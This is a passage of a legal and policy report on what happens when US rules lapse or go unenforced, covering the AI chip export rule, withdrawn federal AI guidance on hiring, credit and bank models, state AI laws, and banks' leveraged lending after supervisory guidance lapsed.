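At the same meeting, Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said some companies had heard that they could still use the licence exceptions the Diffusion Rule had created. If the rule was no longer in effect, its exceptions presumably were not either, and a company that used one might have been shipping without authorization. Other members were unsure whether the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 still applied.

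Law firms gave more cautious advice in 2026. After the GAO decision that May, Pillsbury told exporters to keep checking transactions against the Diffusion Rule, and said only that companies would "arguably" have relied on the press release. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, warned exporters in June not to treat the policy as a "blanket safe harbor". Greenberg Traurig, which had earlier described the Biden-era restrictions as revoked, told clients that the November 2023 requirement "remains fully in force".

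### Voluntary self-disclosure

A company that thinks it broke the rules during the gap can report itself, which BIS treats as a reason to reduce the penalty. Since September 2024, its regulations have also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation as a reason to increase the penalty.

The procedure starts with a short notice, which the company's senior management must authorize. The company then has 180 days to send a full account, and BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years. The company gets credit only if it discloses before the government has learned of the matter elsewhere and opened an inquiry. BIS can still refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides for itself how much weight to give the disclosure.

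Disclosure also triggers General Prohibition 10, because BIS presumes that a company that has reported a possible violation knows about it. The company then needs BIS's permission to service the goods, collect them or do most other things with them, but it only has to notify BIS to bring them back to the United States. Permission covers only future dealings, so the company remains liable for the original sale.

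Sellers had little reason to disclose sales to buyers with no Chinese parent, since BIS had said publicly that it would not act on those sales. The guidance of 31 May 2026 gave sellers a much stronger reason to disclose sales of top-band chips to Chinese-owned buyers abroad. A seller could still argue that its earlier sales were lawful, but if it stays silent and loses that argument, BIS may count the silence against it.

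### Fair notice

The Constitution's guarantee of due process bars the government from punishing someone who could not have known what the law required. This defence does not depend on the APA, so the export control exemption does not remove it.

The leading case on regulations is *General Electric v. EPA* (1995). GE dismantled electrical transformers that contained PCBs, which are toxic chemicals. EPA's rules required companies to flush the transformers with solvent and incinerate the contaminated liquid. GE first distilled the used solvent to reuse some of it, and EPA fined the company $25,000 for the extra step. The D.C. Circuit accepted EPA's reading of its rules but threw out the fine. The court asked whether a company acting in good faith could identify the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. It concluded that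 GE could not have, partly because EPA itself had struggled to settle on a reading.

The Supreme Court applied the same principle in a second *FCC v. Fox* case, in 2012. It set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings against Fox and ABC because the Commission had applied its 2004 indecency policy to programmes they had broadcast in 2002 and 2003. The Commission had fined ABC and its affiliates about $1.2 million. It had not fined Fox, and it promised not to hold the broadcasts against Fox later. The justices held that this promise was not enough, because the statute still allowed the Commission to consider past offences when it set future penalties. An exporter that can rely only on a press release has a similar problem.

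How well would the defence work for the chip rule? It depends on the sale.

- A seller that shipped top-band chips to a Malaysian-owned company in October 2025 has a good argument. Under the *General Electric* test an agency's public statements count as well as the Code, and the press release plainly covered this sale.
- A seller that shipped to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company has a weaker one. The press release was ambiguous about this sale, but at least one large law firm had read it correctly in 2025.
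- Data centres that rented computing power to Chinese customers before November 2026 probably have the best argument of all. In the advisory opinions that Wiley cites, BIS had treated their conduct as lawful, which is worth more than a promise not to pursue them.

Fair notice protects a company only for conduct that came before the agency made its position clear. For sales to Chinese-owned buyers, the agency had done so by 31 May 2026.

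### Official statements and criminal charges

A criminal defendant can argue that an official said the conduct was legal. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the government prosecuted a company under an 1899 statute for discharging waste into a river. The Army Corps of Engineers had long read that statute as covering only waste that obstructed ships. The Supreme Court held that the company should have been allowed to show that the Corps had misled it.

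The defence requires a statement about what the law permits, so a promise not to prosecute doesn't qualify. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, drew this distinction in *United States v. McIntosh* (2016). Congress had barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. The court held that defendants who had fully complied with those state laws could use the spending ban to stop their prosecutions. But it warned that marijuana remained illegal under federal law, and that if Congress restored the money, prosecutors could charge people for conduct during the ban, up to five years back.

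In an export case, a press release would help a company most in arguing that it lacked intent. A company that sincerely believed it needed no licence did not break the law willfully. Civil penalties do not require intent, so this argument would at most reduce them.

### Good-faith reliance written into statutes

In some fields, Congress has protected anyone who follows an official interpretation that the agency later withdraws, but the export control statute has no such protection.

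| Statute | What a company may rely on |
|---|---|
| Truth in Lending Act and Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A rule or official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or an interpretation from staff whom the Bureau has authorized to give one |
| Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, for minimum wage and overtime claims | A written ruling or interpretation from the head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, or that office's enforcement policy towards a class of employers |
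| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, on employment discrimination | A written interpretation or opinion of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) |

The wording is similar in all of them. The Truth in Lending Act protects an act done "in good faith in conformity with" an official interpretation, "notwithstanding that after such act or omission has occurred" the interpretation "is amended, rescinded, or determined by judicial or other authority to be invalid". The word "after" makes the protection depend on the official position on the day the company acted.

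For example, a lender that relied on the Labor Department's 2006 letter to pay its mortgage loan officers no overtime in 2008 has a complete defence for that year, even though the department withdrew the letter in March 2010. The lender has no such defence for overtime worked in April 2010, and employees can claim back pay, usually doubled, for up to two years, or three if the violation was willful. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the Supreme Court cited this reliance defence as one of the protections companies have when an agency changes its interpretation.

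Withdrawing an interpretation does not make the conduct it approved illegal. A lender that still follows guidance the government withdrew in 2025 may be obeying the statute, but if sued, it has to persuade a court of that without the defence that it relied on official guidance.

To invoke these clauses, a company must show that it followed the interpretation and, under the wage and discrimination statutes, that it also relied on it. The agency also decides which of its documents count. Under the EEOC's regulations, a company can rely only on a few kinds of document, such as a formal opinion letter or a Federal Register notice that the Commission has specifically designated as an interpretation. Ordinary web pages and technical assistance, the form most AI guidance took, do not qualify.

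The wage statute comes closest to protecting companies during a non-enforcement policy, since it explicitly mentions enforcement policies. But the members of Congress who negotiated the final text explained that such a policy protects an employer only if the policy was based on the view that the conduct was lawful, or led the employer to believe so in good faith. An employer that knows it is breaking the law and simply expects no enforcement is not protected.

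### Other people who can sue

Almost nobody outside the federal government can enforce export controls against a company. The statute gives competitors and members of the public no right to sue. GAO describes Commerce as having exclusive responsibility for investigating violations and enforcing the controls, but federal prosecutors can still bring criminal cases, and the Defense Department can suspend a company from government contracts over export violations.

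A federal agency's inaction matters much less in lending and employment. A rejected borrower who suspects discrimination has up to five years to sue the lender, whatever the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does. A job applicant must first file a complaint with the EEOC, but if the agency does nothing, the applicant can ask for a notice of the right to sue and then go to court. State attorneys general can enforce federal consumer finance rules against many companies, and they can also enforce their own states' laws.

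A company may also be liable under its contracts. Loan agreements and supply contracts commonly require a company to comply with all applicable laws, and few make an exception for laws the government isn't enforcing. A lender that wanted to get out of a loan could argue that an unlicensed sale during the gap was a default. A company that acquires another may also inherit its violations. In 2002 the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich agreed to pay $1.76 million over unlicensed exports, some of them made by a business before Sigma-Aldrich bought it.

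### A worked decision

Companies in a gap often treat the problem as a bet. The numbers below are illustrative, and so are all the probabilities.

A distributor can make a $10 million sale that would earn it $2 million. If the government later enforces the rule, the penalty is twice the value of the sale, or $20 million. If the chance of enforcement is *p*, the sale earns an average of $2 million minus *p* times $20 million. That is a gain of $1 million at a 5% chance and a loss of $2 million at 20%. Refusing the sale earns nothing, so selling is better on average only if the chance of enforcement is below 10%.

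That chance is the product of the chances that a future administration wants to bring such cases, finds this sale, and defeats the company's defences. For a Malaysian-owned buyer, the distributor might estimate these at 10%, 50% and 40%, or 2% overall, which makes the sale look attractive. For the subsidiary of a Chinese company, it might estimate them at 50%, 50% and 80%, or 20% overall, and the sale loses money on average.

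The break-even point moves a great deal with the other assumptions. Each row below changes one thing about the original case.

| Assumption | Sale pays if the chance of enforcement is below |
|---|---|
| Original case | 10% |
| The penalty comes four years later, and the company values future money at 8% less a year | 13.6% |
| The penalty equals the value of the sale, not twice that | 20% |
| The company also loses its export privileges, which costs it another $30 million | 4% |
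| Refusing also loses $1 million of profit on the customer's other orders | 15% |
| The customer is as likely to wait a year for clear rules as to leave | 5.4% |
| The customer will certainly wait a year | 0.7% |

The last two rows matter most in practice. If the customer will wait, the distributor loses only about $150,000 by delaying the sale, because it still earns the $2 million a year later. Even a tiny risk of a $20 million penalty is then not worth taking. Going ahead looks sensible mainly when a rival would take the sale. A delayed penalty has little effect on the result.

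Because the penalty formula has a fixed minimum, small sales carry more risk relative to their profit than large ones. A $100,000 sale that earns $20,000 risks a fine of up to $374,474, so it is profitable on average only if the chance of enforcement is below about 5%.

The model treats each sale separately, but a new administration that decided to enforce the rule would probably look at all of them. If the distributor makes 20 sales, each with a 5% risk, its expected total gain is $20 million. If the government penalizes all 20, the distributor loses $360 million, which would bankrupt many distributors. The model also leaves out legal fees and the income lost if General Prohibition 10 stops the company from servicing what it sold. It assumes that the people deciding will bear the cost, although a sales manager who collects a bonus in 2025 may have left long before a penalty in 2030.

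The calculation also leaves out the harm that the rule was meant to prevent, and the fact that directors may not lawfully make this bet if they know the sale is illegal. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," a judge in that state, where many large US companies are incorporated, wrote in a 2011 case about the mining company Massey Energy. Writing the calculation down adds another risk, because investigators who found it would have good evidence that the company knew it needed a licence and shipped anyway, which prosecutors have to prove.

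## What remained after other US AI orders and guidance were withdrawn?

The chip rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, although officials declined to enforce it. Most of the other federal AI measures that the Trump administration dropped were executive orders or guidance, which a president or an agency can end in a day. But much of that guidance explained statutes that stayed in force, so companies still had to comply but no longer had the official explanation of how.

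Employers whose software rejects job applicants face a different problem from exporters. Exporters could read exactly what the chip rule required but had to guess whether anybody would enforce it. Employers can be fairly sure that discrimination law will be enforced, because rejected applicants can sue, but they have to work out how a 1964 statute applies to a ranking algorithm. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told TechTarget that the federal hiring guidance was only an attempt to help employers understand how existing law applied to such tools.

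### Reports from the developers of the largest models

One duty did depend on an executive order, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of the order gave instructions to agencies, but section 4.2 also affected private companies. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The company had to describe its training plans, its protection of the model's weights, and its safety test results. Owners of computing clusters above a threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. A cluster of that size running at full speed would need about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

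Biden based this on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies to judge whether industry can meet defence needs. Critics doubted that the Act allowed this. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a Mercatus Center brief, discusses how a president could use the Act lawfully.

Commerce had collected a first round of answers from the major developers by September 2024, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. That month BIS proposed making the survey regular. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), companies above the thresholds would have notified BIS every quarter, and those with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that.

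President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had made the proposal final. A proposed rule is not binding, so no regulation was left in force but unenforced. The revocation ended the president's instruction to BIS but not the power behind it. BIS uses the same section of the Defense Production Act, and a regulation from long before 2023, to require other industries to answer its surveys. A later president could send AI developers the same questions without a new law, provided the Act is still in force. Congress had set nearly all of the Act's powers to expire on 30 September 2025 unless it extended them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

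The Commerce Department turned to voluntary arrangements instead. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to design a framework under which a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order also says that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes mandatory licensing.

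The voluntary scheme is less transparent than the mandatory one it followed. Under the 2023 order, a developer could compare its training run with a published threshold. Under the 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are covered. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. Nolan's sources said that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, that it does not clearly define either phrase, and that it seems to leave out models whose weights anyone can download.

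Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called this a "de facto licensing regime". It isn't legally one, because developers can decline to take part. But smaller labs told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer models the government had seen, which puts pressure on them to take part even without a legal duty. In September a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to release the text (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Later that month technology companies signed a separate accord at the White House, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

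### The hiring guidance

The EEOC, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, had published two main documents on AI. One, from May 2022, covered the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and came with a tip sheet for workers. The other, from May 2023, dealt with Title VII, which covers race, sex, religion and national origin. Both disappeared from the agency's website after Andrea Lucas became acting chair in January 2025, according to Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). One page on AI and disability remained, but the National Law Review found that its links to the guidance, the tips and the agency's algorithmic fairness initiative no longer worked.

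Lucas could do this alone because the documents were technical assistance, which the commissioners had never voted on. The commissioners had voted to adopt the EEOC's 2024 guidance on workplace harassment and later voted to revoke it, as described in ArentFox Schiff's *EEOC Votes to Revoke 2024 Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace*. That revocation therefore left a dated decision, while the removal of the AI documents left only dead links and press reports. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* reported that the EEOC had removed material while reviewing it under the president's order on Biden-era AI policies, and that the agency declined to comment.

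Employers' statutory duties remain. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly prohibited hiring practices that exclude one group more than another without good reason, even unintentionally (*disparate impact*). The ADA prohibits selection methods that screen out people because of a disability, unless the employer can justify them. Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination* advised employers that both prohibitions apply fully to AI tools.

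Federal enforcement, however, has weakened. A memo of 15 September 2025 told the EEOC's field offices how to handle disparate impact complaints. According to *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability*, the agency planned to close all of them by the end of that month and send the complainants letters allowing them to sue. The agency also cut the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), and cases about software depend heavily on such people. A complainant who gets a letter has 90 days to sue, at their own expense and usually without the employer's data. Bloomberg Government noted that an algorithm also leaves no trail of human decisions for a plaintiff to follow.

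### Two hiring tools

Employers mainly lost guidance on the calculations used to check a selection tool's results. Bloomberg Government described the removed 2023 document as endorsing the four-fifths rule, under which a tool looks suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, so removing the document did not abolish it. But the document also warned employers that the rule is only a rough check and cannot always replace a test of statistical significance.

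Suppose an employer's software chooses whom to interview, and the employer is comparing two versions.

| | Men passed | Women passed | Women's rate as a share of men's | How often chance alone would produce such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 120 of 400 (30%) | 66 of 300 (22%) | 73% | About once in 56 tries |
| Tool B | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 2,700 of 10,000 (27%) | 90% | About three times in a million |

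Tool A fails the four-fifths rule and Tool B passes it easily, but the evidence that the software itself favours men is far stronger for Tool B because its sample is so large. A court could find disparate impact in either case, though some courts also ask whether the gap is big enough to matter. If a court finds disparate impact, the employer must show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business. The employer can still lose if the applicants show that it refused a less discriminatory alternative.

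None of this changed in January 2025. But an employer that remembers only "80%" from an old news story would now approve Tool B, and it could no longer catch the mistake by reading the official page, which has been removed.

The guidance also warned that an employer may be liable for a tool it bought from a vendor. Whether the vendor is also liable is at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a private suit in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting platform and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. He sued Workday, the vendor, in 2023.

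The EEOC filed a brief in 2024 supporting Mobley's lawsuit against Workday. That July, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers because they had allegedly handed the task of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025, four months after the EEOC removed its guidance, she let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the ruling did not decide the question.

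Mobley's case is good evidence that the statutes work without the guidance, since the judge did not need either of the removed documents to let it go ahead. It is weaker evidence that private suits can replace the agency, because his age claim falls under a third statute that the removed documents did not cover, and it took him more than two years to reach the stage of notifying other applicants.

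### Explaining a refusal of credit

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew its guidance much more openly, in a Federal Register notice on 12 May 2025 that covered 67 documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists Circular 2022-03, on credit decisions by complex algorithms, among them. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that "multiple" of the 67 dealt with AI-based refusals.

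Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns somebody down must tell them why, or tell them that they can ask. Regulation B, the legislative rule under that statute, requires the reasons to be specific and to be the main ones behind the decision. Saying that an applicant missed a qualifying score is not enough. The 2022 circular applied this to machine learning and concluded that lenders must still give these reasons when their models are too complex to explain. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from a sample form. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

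The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, so a lender whose model cannot produce reasons still has a compliance problem. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a legal reference work, notes that the notice "does not question the content, analysis, or conclusions" of any of the withdrawn documents, which included the circulars. The CFPB instead argued that agencies should not use guidance to create new obligations, citing an executive order from Trump's first term that Biden had already rescinded, according to RegReport's *Acting CFPB head Vought rescinds 67 guidance documents issued since 2011* (2025).

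The notice also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, and told the Bureau's staff not to rely on the documents in the meantime. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes them as withdrawn while a review continues. A lender therefore cannot treat the circulars as the Bureau's view, but has no reason to think the Bureau holds the opposite view.

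A careful lender would probably keep following the circulars, even where their withdrawal has ended its good-faith reliance defence, because their interpretation of the regulation is a natural one. Rejected applicants, bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission can still enforce the same statute. The Bureau itself went on pursuing cases over mortgage lending and consumer reporting, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025). In November 2025 it proposed amending Regulation B itself to remove disparate impact. The proposal, on which it took comments, left the duty to give reasons unchanged.

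### Bank models, and the exclusion of generative AI

Banks received replacement guidance, but it leaves out the newest technology. Since 2011, federal regulators had told banks how to manage *model risk*, the danger of losing money or breaking the law because a model is wrong or misused. They asked banks to test their models, have independent staff check them, and monitor them in use. On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced that guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents they rescinded, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

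The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC expects the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) are "not within the scope" because they are new and changing quickly.

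In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House that the old guidance was still "an effective foundation", even for AI, and that clarifying it would help banks adopt the technology. Instead, after April, banks had new advice on using conventional statistical models for lending but less than before on using large language models for the same job. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argued that the real risk lay in removing a framework without replacing it. That slightly overstates the change, because it was always arguable whether the 2011 guidance, which defined models as producing "quantitative estimates", covered systems that write prose. But examiners and banks could at least apply it by analogy, which the new guidance rules out.

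The regulators promised to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The Daily Record (2026) noted in June that such a request creates no rules, and reported that regulators were looking more closely at lenders' AI. By October they were stepping up that work over fears for financial stability, according to six people interviewed for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

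On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), where the term again means AI. The framework, which the OCC (2026) says it prepared with the help of AI, has sixteen components, including testing, human oversight and audit. According to a footnote, the April principles cover models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is mainly for generative and agentic models. It covers credit decisions and advises examiners to judge a system more by the harm it could do and how much it can do unsupervised than by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can move money may therefore need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

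National banks had no federal text on generative AI in this field for about six and a half months, and it is debatable whether the OCC's November framework ended that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. Banks now know roughly what examiners may ask about, but they still have no official statement of what a satisfactory answer would be. Most compliance departments will presumably treat the questions as the standard.

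The framework also applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### The memos on the government's own AI

By contrast, the White House left its rules for federal agencies' own use of AI in place until it replaced them. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had told agencies in memo M-24-10 to test and monitor AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using any that did not comply by December 2024. The memo carried out part of Biden's order, but Trump did not revoke the memo when he revoked the order. Three days later, he gave OMB 60 days to revise it and a companion memo on buying AI. OMB took 70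 days, issuing two new memos on 3 April 2025 that explicitly rescinded and replaced the old ones.

The old memo applied until the day the new one replaced it. A 2020 statute had made this outcome more likely because it requires OMB to give agencies guidance on AI, so OMB could not withdraw the memo without replacing it.

The replacement was still looser for a while. The new memo kept many of the safeguards, now for "high-impact" AI, but gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put them in place. An agency that had missed the December 2024 deadline gained about sixteen months. Unlike with a repeal gap, anyone could see this delay by comparing the dates in the two documents.

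### What companies did afterwards

There is little public evidence on whether companies relaxed their practices after the withdrawals, largely because the relevant documents are private. Employers do not have to file bias tests with the federal government. Lenders send their reasons for credit decisions only to the applicant. Bank examination reports are confidential, as were AI developers' answers to the Commerce Department. If companies in all of these fields had done so, no public record would show it.

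Indirect evidence from New York City makes it doubtful that many employers were following voluntary federal advice closely enough for its removal to change much. Since July 2023 a city law has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish the results. In early 2024 a team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely decide the outcome and lets each employer judge whether its tool does. But few employers published anything even under a law with fines, and the federal guidance was still online at the time.

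The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers each year on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. These scores show that voluntary disclosure is uneven, but they provide very little evidence about the effect of revoking the order. The researchers changed the questions and the set of companies between the two years, and the order had required confidential reports, which the index does not measure.

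### State laws as substitutes

States have filled part of the space, mostly for hiring and for the largest AI models. The National Law Review described four states as writing their own rules on AI in hiring. These are some of the state measures already on the books:

| State measure | In force from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Employers keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, and a court may consider whether they tested for bias |
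| Illinois amendment to its Human Rights Act | January 2026 | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell people when they use it |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | January 2026 | Nobody may develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the largest models publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state |

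Of the withdrawn federal rules, those for AI developers have the closest state replacement. California's law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the order that Trump revoked, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The public sees more under this law than under the federal order, which kept developers' reports to the Commerce Department secret. However, the law provides no reports to the federal government, which had wanted the information for national security.

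State laws protect some job applicants and not others. The Illinois law restates much of what Title VII already requires and lets a state agency act when the EEOC will not. The Texas law requires less than federal law. A Texas employer that reads only the state statute could conclude that an unintended gap between men and women is legal, though Title VII still makes the employer liable. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covered lending as well as hiring, but in August 2025, while companies were preparing for it, the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

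The administration wants fewer state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order against differing state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states. In June 2026 House members were working on a discussion draft of a federal AI statute, *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

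An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Companies have to obey the law unless a court blocks it or it is overridden by Congress or an agency using power that Congress gave it. The federal government also weakened its position in court by withdrawing its own guidance. The usual argument, that a state law conflicts with a federal rule, is hard to make when there is no federal rule. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat engine maker argued that state law could not hold it liable for selling an engine without a propeller guard, because the Coast Guard had studied such guards and decided not to require them. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a federal decision not to regulate did not stop the states from doing so. An employer in Chicago that drops its bias tests because the EEOC took down its guidance would therefore still have to follow Illinois law.

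## How did financial firms behave when rules lapsed?

Employers and AI developers leave little public evidence of how they respond when the government drops a rule. Financial firms leave more because they report much of their business to regulators and data companies, and economists have studied this data. After a rule lapses, a firm can return to its earlier practices (reversion), keep following the rule (continued compliance), or delay decisions until the law is clearer (waiting).

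The effect of a regulatory gap is the difference between how firms act when they are unsure about a rule and how they act once they know it is gone. A return to earlier behavior does not by itself show such an effect, because a bank that makes riskier loans after its regulator stops applying a limit might have done the same after a clear repeal.

### Risky company loans

A leveraged loan goes to a company that already has a lot of debt or a poor credit rating, often to pay for a buyout. A bank typically arranges the loan and sells much of it to investors. On 21 March 2013 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued guidance asking banks to apply stricter standards to these loans. Its best-known threshold was debt of six times a company's yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. A buyout that left a company earning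 $100 million a year by that measure with more than $600 million of debt would attract the regulators' scrutiny.

This was guidance, not a regulation, so the doubt that followed was about what bank examiners would do. But examiners could issue "matters requiring attention", which are instructions to fix a problem, and a bank that ignored them risked formal enforcement.

Banks did little at first to comply with the guidance, which Abuzov, Herpfer and Steri (2023), in *Do Banks Compete on Non-Price Terms?*, attribute to uncertainty about what it covered. In the summer of 2014 regulators sent several banks letters demanding immediate attention, beginning with Credit Suisse, and that November they published a clarification. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only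 after the clarification. In an earlier post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016), the same researchers dated the fall in lending to the start of 2013. The dates may differ because the post used a different definition, counting only loans that paid at least 2.5 percentage points over a benchmark rate.

Much of the business moved to nonbanks, such as private equity firms, which the guidance did not cover. Nonbanks also borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund this lending, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks indirectly. Researchers disagree about whether the loans got worse. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, but Biswas, Ozkan and Yin, in *Non-bank lending and firm performance*, found that companies that borrowed from nonbanks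 were less profitable afterwards and less closely monitored.

Abuzov and colleagues measured the shift by comparing companies that had last borrowed from a bank with companies that had last borrowed from a nonbank. After November 2014, the chance that a bank's customer took its next loan from a nonbank rose from 3.3% to 5.1%. Among the companies that switched, the share of *covenant-lite* loans, which don't regularly test the borrower's finances, rose from 11.9% to 73.6%. Banks kept other customers partly by charging less, as their interest rates fell by about half a percentage point relative to nonbanks' rates.

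### Four months of silence, then two speeches

On 19 October 2017 GAO told Senator Pat Toomey that the leveraged lending guidance was a rule under the CRA. The regulators neither sent it to Congress nor withdrew it. In early November, Davis Polk's *Leveraged Lending* (2017) described the guidance as in "an uncomfortable state of limbo". The law firm thought the guidance was no longer effective, but warned that examiners might still apply it in confidential examinations.

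*Banking Regulators Signal Movement Away from Leveraged Lending Guidance* (Leicht, Mincemoyer and colleagues, 2018) describes a congressional hearing on 27 February 2018 at which a congressman cited reports from banks that examiners were still treating the leveraged lending guidance as binding. Jerome Powell, the new Federal Reserve chairman, replied that it was not binding and that the Fed was making sure its supervisors knew this. On the same day Joseph Otting, head of the OCC, told a conference that banks should be able to do the leveraged lending they wanted if they had the capital and staff to manage it safely.

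Even then, Leicht and colleagues, lawyers at White & Case, advised banks to ask their examiners what loan terms they would accept and not to ignore instructions they had already received. In effect, they advised banks to wait at least until the examiners answered. Global banks also had a reason to keep complying, because the European Central Bank had based its own guidance partly on the American limits.

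Some banks quickly resumed lending above the old marker of six times earnings. One banker told Andrew Berlin, who was reporting that spring for the loan-market news service LPC, that "for good assets, regulated banks are doing whatever they want." Berlin found regulated banks offering debt of 7.5 and 7.75 times earnings for two buyouts. At 7.5 times, a company earning $100 million would have $750 million of debt, $150 million more than at the old marker. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had underwritten another deal at 7.3 times, which closed in March.

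Berlin's examples show that banks were willing to exceed the limit, but not how often they did. The average for buyouts led by regulated banks since the third quarter of 2017 was still 5.5 times earnings, against 6.98 times for other lenders. That average is a poor measure of the regulatory gap, because it starts before GAO's decision and mixes months of uncertainty with the weeks after the two speeches.

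Banks took longer to win back customers. Lenders that had gained customers under the guidance did not automatically lose them when bank examiners became less strict. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Competes With Unregulated Banks for the Riskiest Loans* reported in 2018 that ten of the most closely regulated banks had arranged about 54% of new US leveraged loans that year, down from about 70% in 2013. Deals with debt above seven times earnings were still rare.

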